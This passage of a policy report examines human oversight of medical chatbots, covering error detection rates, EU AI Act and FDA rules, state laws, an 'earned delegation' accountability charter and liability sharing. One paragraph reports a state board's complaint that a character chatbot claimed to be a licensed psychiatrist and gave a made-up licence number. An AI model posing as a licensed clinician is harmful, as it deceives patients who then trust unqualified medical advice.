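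Software could do some of the reading. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a program that checks each claim in an answer against heart-disease guidelines. A single run found 36% to 41% of the hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Of 606 claims that the program marked as contradicting the guideline, 284 were real hallucinations and 37 were mismatches between versions of the guidelines. At those rates, one run would find roughly 70 to 80 of the agency's 200 errors and raise a similar number of false alarms, so the program would be useful alongside human checks but a poor replacement for them.

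The simplest remedy is to stop the chatbot from generating dose intervals itself. It could ask for the person's age and previous doses, then display the matching row of the official schedule. It might still choose the wrong row, but staff could test every row before launch. When the schedule changes, a named official should suspend the chatbot's answers about that vaccine while staff replace the old page and rerun their test questions. The agency should then publish what changed so that people who asked earlier can see it.

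### Scanning for outbreaks

Outbreak-detection software long predates ChatGPT. *AI-driven epidemic intelligence* describes HealthMap, which has monitored online news since 2006, and BlueDot, a commercial service that detected the first COVID-19 outbreak before public-health agencies warned of it. EPIWATCH, from the University of New South Wales, now uses language models among other tools to process media and official reports in many languages, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*.

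A false alert can frighten people and send staff to the wrong place. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches, seemed promising at first but later greatly overestimated the amount of flu, partly because it didn't account for how news coverage changed what people searched for. Language models used to monitor social media could make a similar mistake, because many posts about an illness may repeat a single rumour, which a chatbot may have written.

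A person should confirm a signal before the agency issues an alert. An epidemiologist would open the original reports, check the dates and places, look for a second source that doesn't rely on the first, and call the local health department. These checks take time, and a few hours can matter in an outbreak, so the software can send unconfirmed signals to the agency's duty staff immediately, as long as nothing goes to hospitals or the public without confirmation.

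The software has to flag few enough reports for an epidemiologist to review. If it reads 50,000 reports a day, flags all ten that describe real outbreaks, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the epidemiologist gets about 510 flags. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 17 hours. Grouping reports of the same event and ranking events by size and severity would shorten the list. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* compares models with human experts at extracting such details from posts about outbreaks of conjunctivitis, an eye infection.

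Confirming the system's signals catches false alarms but not outbreaks that the software missed. Someone also needs to read a sample of the discarded reports each week, and compare the signals with the outbreaks that health departments later confirmed.

### Where clinicians are scarce

In some countries, an agency would struggle to find staff for any of this review. Reading all 100,000 of the vaccine chatbot's conversations each month would take more than ten full-time staff. If a district drew them from its 12 nurses, almost nobody would be left to give vaccines. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue more generally in a Lancet Viewpoint that constant human review is unrealistic in such places. A rule that staff can't follow may be worse than no rule if it leads a ministry to believe that somebody is checking.

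For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 health AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, who regarded human oversight as indispensable. One described a team that reviews the AI's answers every day. But the interviews also indicated that many local developers and regulators lack training in AI ethics and governance, and so depend on foreign experts. The interviewees came from projects with the same Canadian funder, so teams without such support may find daily review much harder.

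Mourão and Juliasse argue against accepting weaker oversight in poorer countries because harm falls mostly on people with the least power to spot an error, contest a decision or seek redress. Staff shortages increase reliance on chatbots, and vendors may face less scrutiny than they would in a rich country. A company could then test an unreliable product on people who have no other source of advice and no practical way to complain.

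The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A ministry short of nurses has a good reason not to have them read every answer, but it can still approve sources, restrict topics, display fixed dose schedules and keep the power to switch the chatbot off. These measures take little clinical time per user. A ministry that can't manage them shouldn't use a chatbot to give advice on medicines or vaccine doses, though it could still use one to give clinic opening hours.

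Mourão and Juliasse propose that poorly resourced health systems adopt their charter in three phases. The first requires only a statement of intended and excluded uses, a risk tier and a named responsible party. The second adds a way for staff to override the tool and one safety measure, reported separately for different groups of patients. The third adds complete logs and regular independent review. A regional body could supply the template and audit several countries' tools together.

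The phases are sensible for harmless uses, but staff can't tell from paperwork alone that a chatbot is giving wrong dose intervals. A vaccine chatbot should have at least the second phase in place before launch, however poor the country. Mourão and Juliasse acknowledge that nobody has estimated what the pathway would cost, and that patients and frontline staff from poorer countries did not help design it.

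Pooling reviewers across countries would help most with reading the chatbot's answers. If five countries that share a language and a vaccine schedule ran the same chatbot, one team could check its dosing answers for all of them. Where schedules differ, the team would need a separate set of correct answers for each country. Another way to use scarce expertise is to have experts answer the questions a chatbot can't, as nurse-midwives do for ASHABot. This depends on the chatbot detecting which questions it can't answer.

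People can seek redress only if they learn that the advice was wrong. A notice on the chatbot's screen won't reach a mother who borrowed a neighbour's phone to ask one question. The ministry could broadcast important corrections on local radio and have community health workers pass them on. These workers could also collect complaints from people who can't read or have no phone, and send the complaints to the official who can have the chatbot corrected.

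## Legal requirements and named responsibility

A health institution's definition of oversight has to satisfy the law as well as protect patients. Existing rules settle parts of that definition, such as who may act as a reviewer and when patients must be told that software wrote a message. But the European Union's AI Act, the US guidance on clinical software and California's disclaimer law do not specify the numbers an institution most needs: how long a review should take, what share of errors reviewers must catch, and how many outputs they should sample.

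### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. It divides them between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

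- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article does not require anyone to approve each medical output. Oversight by a human in the loop or on the loop could satisfy it, provided that oversight suits the system's risks, autonomy and context.

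Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these requirements, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. Flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the 2025 diagnostic trial.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act sets no similar minimum for emergency triage.

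The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out hospitals' own duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is too short for errors that can cause harm much later, such as a missing allergy, because the hospital may have deleted the log before anyone needs it to trace the error.

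Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so it does not specify how many reviewers they need or limit each reviewer's workload. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy association IAPP, notes that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is in charge, but not whether that person has time to review the chatbot's output.

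The example clinic could probably meet most of these requirements on paper with nurses who catch only a third of serious errors. It could train them, warn them about automation bias and let them reject any draft or stop the chatbot. A regulator would still have grounds to object, because Article 14 also requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks. The outcome therefore depends largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The clinic would pass a checklist but fail a test that planted errors in the chatbot's drafts and measured how many the nurses caught.

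### When the European duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a guide for hospitals published in June, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU postponed it in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. A triage chatbot might fall under both annexes, so a hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

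If a private clinic starts using a high-risk chatbot before the relevant date, the duties will apply only once the chatbot's design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, so the exemption may not last long. For older systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The amending regulation also weakened a general duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be competent and trained. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They include a duty to ensure that people know when they are dealing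 with an AI system.

Hospitals seem to need the delay. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the EU in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost an organisation up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Hospitals also have to decide which systems are high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues place patient triage algorithms in that group, but put symptom checkers on a hospital's website in a group with lighter rules, mainly on transparency. The distinction is hard to maintain, because a symptom checker that advises going to hospital tonight is performing triage. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A hospital should meanwhile record its reasons for each classification, as IAPP warns that "it is just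 a chatbot" is not an adequate legal analysis.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, issued guidance on this question on 29 January 2026. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
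2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations and so avoid relying primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how it works and how it performed in studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected information about the patient. To give a nurse something specific to check, a draft about a blood thinner, for example, might come with the recorded dose, the guideline behind the advice, and a warning that the record contains no recent kidney test.

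Under the FDA's guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and because urgency makes automation bias worse. The FDA's examples roughly show where the boundary lies. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can also avoid enforcement. It is less clear how the rules apply to decisions in between, such as whether a patient needs an appointment this week. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA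 has still not explained when a decision is time-critical.

The FDA considers how urgent a decision is, but not how many drafts the reviewer has to approve. A question about a mild side effect can wait until tomorrow, but a nurse with 200 drafts to approve before going home may spend only a few seconds on the draft answer. The FDA notes in its guidance that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but it sets no pass mark for those tests.

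The fourth criterion is circular in the same way as AMIA's principles. A product can be exempt from device regulation partly because a clinician will be able to check it, but its maker does not have to show that clinicians catch its errors. The FDA cannot fix this by rewriting its guidance, because the criterion comes from a statute. A hospital can avoid the problem by asking the vendor for measurements of how often clinicians catch the product's errors, even if the product is not a device.

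Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, though under other policies the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules. Covington points out that the 2026 guidance otherwise focuses on tools for professionals. The example clinic's chatbot is hard to classify because a nurse reads the draft first but the advice is for the patient. The clinic should ask the vendor to state in writing how it classifies the product and why. The guidance is not binding.

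### State rules on messages, therapy and medical titles

When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires the message to include a disclaimer that AI wrote it and an explanation of how to reach a person. In an audio message, the disclaimer must come at both the start and the end. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed this requirement as existing law.

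Under the text in Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, the clinic doesn't need the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption does not define a review. A nurse who approved a long draft in six seconds could hardly claim to have read it, but the exemption would probably still apply if a nurse read every word and missed a wrong dose. Because the exemption applies to each message separately, a clinic that reads a 10% sample would need disclaimers on any of the other 90% that contained clinical information.

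The exemption lets a clinic omit the disclaimer even when review is poor. If nurses caught a third of the serious errors in the example clinic's 350 weekly replies about medicines, about five seriously wrong replies would still go out each week, with no notice that a chatbot had drafted them. A patient who knew might question a strange dose. But patients may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears on every message, and it could make nurses feel less responsible for what they approve. The clinic could keep the disclaimer for a few months and see whether patients report more errors.

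The Medical Board of California (2024) has jurisdiction over physicians who violate the disclaimer rule. The rule concerns disclosure, so a physician who reads a draft and misses an error has not violated it.

A newer California law, AB 1979, requires licensed providers to exercise independent professional judgement when AI informs care and bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions by itself, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). Independent judgement requires more than reading a draft, but an approved draft looks the same whether or not the nurse thought about it. If nurses recorded their own view before seeing the draft, as suggested earlier, the clinic would have some evidence of independent judgement.

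Several states restrict AI therapy. Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work. They may not let AI conduct therapy with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Holland & Knight reports that Nevada also adopted restrictions in 2025, and that Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026.

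No detection rate is needed for conversations that a ban prevents. Illinois law still does not specify how carefully a therapist must check a treatment plan, and a hurried therapist could approve a bad one. States that restrict AI therapy also have to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. For example, a lonely man who talks to a general chatbot every evening may never call this therapy.

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine used an older kind of law, the ban on practising medicine without a licence, to file a complaint against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The board alleges that one chatbot, Emilie, claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to conduct psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight describes this as the first such action by a state medical board against a chatbot. The company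 says its characters are for entertainment and its platform carries disclaimers.

The complaint does not set a standard for oversight or make clear what would happen to a chatbot that offered the same assessments without claiming a licence. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that giving a diagnosis or recommending treatment may be enough to break the law in many states. It also warns that human review may not protect a company if the review is nominal, comes too late or cannot change the recommendation. These are predictions, not court rulings, but they give companies a reason to collect evidence that their reviewers can and do change the chatbot's recommendations.

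### Earned delegation

The World Health Organization's guidance is relevant everywhere but doesn't bind hospitals. Mourão and Juliasse describe its 2021 guidance on AI for health as a set of principles, including transparency, accountability and equity. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images and sound as well as text, reinforces those principles. It also acknowledges that companies have spread these models faster than health systems can govern them, particularly in poorer countries. The principles do not require a hospital to decide, before it starts using a model, who will answer for a failure.

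Mourão and Juliasse illustrate the result with an invented patient who follows a triage chatbot's advice and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician did not write the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor's terms disclaim clinical liability. Each has a plausible defence, so the patient has nobody to hold responsible.

Their remedy, "earned delegation", sets three conditions that a health system must meet before a language model may influence care.

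1. The evidence must be proportionate to the clinical stakes and must come from the setting where staff will use the model, not only from examinations or simulations.
2. Clinicians must have the time, authority and workflow support to question, reject or override the output.
3. The health system must assign responsibility for foreseeable failures to vendors, institutions and clinical services in advance.

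Strength in one condition cannot make up for weakness in another. Even if a chatbot has excellent results, a hospital is not justified in delegating work to it without someone to oversee it. A full team of reviewers is also not enough if nobody is accountable for the errors they miss.

The second condition lists what reviewers need without specifying what they must achieve. It also assumes that clinicians are present, so a health agency's vaccine chatbot could not meet it as written. The agency would instead have to use the measures described earlier, such as approved sources, topic limits and targeted checks of conversations.

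A health system uses the accountability charter to record how it meets the three conditions. The charter includes the permitted uses, the conditions for suspension, the reasons for the risk tier, results for different patient groups, logs and incident reports. Mourão and Juliasse want hospitals to build it into existing procurement, accreditation and review processes, which would give it more force than a separate document would have.

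The charter also sets out who is accountable to whom. The vendor answers to the institution for the model's performance, disclosing its known limitations and announcing changes. The institution's governance body answers to patients and the health authority for approving the use and suspending it when necessary. The clinical department must keep to the approved use, override bad outputs and report incidents. A regulator or health ministry sets minimum requirements and settles disputes.

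This division is clearer than the EU's. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign people to oversight, but, as Mourão and Juliasse point out, it does not require a hospital to decide who is responsible for each foreseeable failure of a particular chatbot.

### The triage-chatbot example

Mourão and Juliasse complete a charter for an imaginary district hospital that wants a chatbot to assess patients' symptoms at first contact. The charter limits the chatbot to adults and excludes mental-health crises and any use as a substitute for a clinician's assessment. Before launch, the hospital runs the chatbot silently on local patients and measures its under-triage rate. After launch, a clinician must confirm every decision about urgency or level of care, and the software sends low-confidence and red-flag cases to a named clinician on call.

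The charter names three responsible people by job title. The vendor's clinical safety officer is responsible for the model's performance and for announcing updates. The hospital's deputy medical director is responsible for the charter itself, the approved use, the risk tier and the design of oversight. The head of emergency services is responsible for overrides and incident reports. Each month, the hospital reviews under-triage by age, sex and language, along with override rates and signs that clinicians are agreeing with almost everything the model suggests. An independent auditor checks the log every quarter.

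The hospital must suspend the chatbot if its under-triage rate exceeds the agreed threshold in two consecutive monthly reviews, or if a "sentinel" case occurs, meaning one grave enough to justify action by itself. The hospital's clinical lead may suspend the chatbot at once and must do so within one working day of a confirmed breach. Restarting it requires new validation and the governance body's approval.

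Mourão and Juliasse let the hospital set the threshold. Suppose a hospital sees 100 real emergencies a month and sets the threshold at 2%. If the true under-triage rate were 1%, the monthly figure would exceed the threshold by chance about 8% of the time, but it would do so two months in a row less than 1% of the time. Waiting for a second month would prevent most false alarms. But if an update raised the true rate to 5%, the chatbot would under-triage about ten emergencies before the second review. The sentinel rule might stop the chatbot sooner if someone recognised a grave case and traced it to the chatbot.

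The hospital also needs to count the chatbot's errors before and after the clinician confirms its output. The later count shows the risk to patients, but it could miss a decline in the chatbot if careful clinicians were catching the extra errors. The earlier count would reveal that decline, though not how many patients the errors reached. Comparing the two counts gives the detection rate.

The deadline of one working day is too long for an emergency department. If the hospital confirmed a breach on Friday afternoon, the chatbot could keep running all weekend. The charter should set the deadline in hours and name a deputy for when the clinical lead is asleep or on holiday.

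Because no institution has tested earned delegation, nobody yet knows whether hospitals would complete the charter honestly or whether it would reduce harm.

### Whether it is fair to name the reviewer

When a chatbot drafts a message that contains an error, clinics may want to name the person who approved it as responsible, because that person is easy to identify and had the last chance to stop the error. Being held responsible can also make people more careful. If nobody has to sign off on a draft, each nurse may assume that someone else has checked it.

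But people can fairly answer only for what they could have done differently, and blaming a nurse for every missed error would punish the nurse for the ordinary limits of human attention. M. C. Elish, whom Mourão and Juliasse cite, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

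Negligence law may protect the nurse, because courts commonly ask whether a reasonably competent colleague would have done better. Most physicians in Biro's simulation missed each error, so a nurse who missed a similar one could argue that most colleagues would have done the same. If that defence succeeded and nobody else was liable, the injured patient would receive no compensation.

Making the institution liable is the simplest alternative. The clinic chooses the chatbot, sets the nurses' workload and can switch the chatbot off. It can also buy insurance, and patients know whom to sue. But a small clinic cannot inspect the model or stop the vendor from changing it. Liability might also discourage the clinic from testing its nurses, because a patient's lawyer could use a measured detection rate of one-third as evidence. Courts or regulators could counter this by treating failure to test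 as a fault in itself.

The vendor is better placed to correct the chatbot's errors, and a single correction helps every customer. The critics of clinician review discussed earlier also want developers to bear more responsibility. Some families have already sued over chatbots' effects on teenagers. Holland & Knight reports that five suits over suicides and severe mental-health crises were settled in January 2026. The families alleged that the products lacked clinical escalation procedures, reliable age checks and warnings to parents. The settlements show that disclaimers may not spare a company the cost of a lawsuit, although they do not establish who was at fault.

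However, vendors don't control how hospitals use their products. VA staff used general chat tools to write clinical notes, and a vendor could reasonably object to paying for harm from a use it had excluded. Full liability might also lead vendors to raise prices or stop serving small clinics and poorer countries.

When parties share liability, each can be held liable for the failures it could have prevented. The table shows a suggested division for the example clinic.

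| Failure | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model without notice, and drafts begin to omit warnings | The vendor |
| Managers double the number of drafts per hour, and nurses miss more errors | The clinic |
| A nurse misses an error that most reviewers would miss | The clinic and the vendor, in shares set by contract |
| A nurse with a reasonable workload approves drafts unread | The nurse, and the clinic for failing to notice |
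| Staff use the chatbot for an excluded task | The clinic, or the vendor if it encouraged that use |
| Nobody answers an escalated message at night | The clinic |

Sharing liability could recreate the problem of the invented patient if each party blamed the others. The clinic could avoid this by compensating the patient first and then recovering the vendor's share under the contract. The charter names the person who must explain a failure but does not settle who pays for it. Fines under the AI Act punish the organisation that broke the rules but do not compensate patients, and Utah's agreements leave malpractice law unchanged.

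A company or agency that offers a chatbot directly to the public should be responsible for the chatbot's errors, because it would be unreasonable to name a clinician as responsible for exchanges they never see. The company or agency can still have a claim against the developer whose model it uses.

The nurse should remain responsible for reading each draft with ordinary care and reporting anything suspicious. The medical director should be responsible for the errors that careful nurses miss, because the director can change the workload, the method of review or the chatbot.

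### A one-page template

The template below combines the charter with the decisions described in earlier sections. An institution should complete one for each use and treat entries such as "as appropriate" or "when necessary" as blank. If it cannot fill in the measured detection rate, it should not rely on review to bring the chatbot's errors within the limit.

| Item | What to fill in |
|---|---|
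| Use | Task, users, setting, model version, excluded uses, and the fallback if the chatbot is unavailable |
| Legal status | Laws that apply, the risk class or device status, and the reasons |
| Possible harm | Worst likely outcome without review, reversibility, delay before it shows, people reached, groups worst affected, and tier |
| Serious error | A definition that includes omissions and wrong urgency |
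| Performance standard | Comparator, metric, and limit after review for each type of message and large patient group |
| Evidence | Local cases tested, errors found, and the highest error rate still possible |
| Timing of review | Before release, after release or sampled, with the share and the deadline |
| Escalation | Triggers, recipient, deadline in minutes, night cover, and what happens if nobody answers |
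| Reviewers | Posts, deputies, qualifications, and training on this chatbot |
| Workload | Most outputs per hour, and what happens to the rest |
| Reviewers' powers | What they can change, whom they can contact, and how they stop the chatbot |
| Detection rate | Rate required, rate measured, number of planted errors, and date of the next test |
| Reducing review | Evidence, number of cases, limit on repeated attempts, and who approves |
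| Restoring review | Events, thresholds, deadline in hours, and reserve staff |
| Updates | Notice from the vendor, tests to repeat, and outputs that return to full review |
| Drift in use | Who reads real prompts, how often, and how records mark chatbot text |
| No clinician present | Approved sources, topic limits, conversations checked, and outside audit |
| Patients and public | Notice that AI is in use, route to a person, way to report harm, and how corrections reach them |
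| Records | Contents of the log, how long to keep it, and who may inspect it |
| Responsibility | Named person for each failure at the vendor, institution and department, and who compensates the patient |
| Switching off | Who can do it at any hour, how quickly, and who approves a restart |
| Expiry | Date on which approval lapses, and who must sign to renew it |
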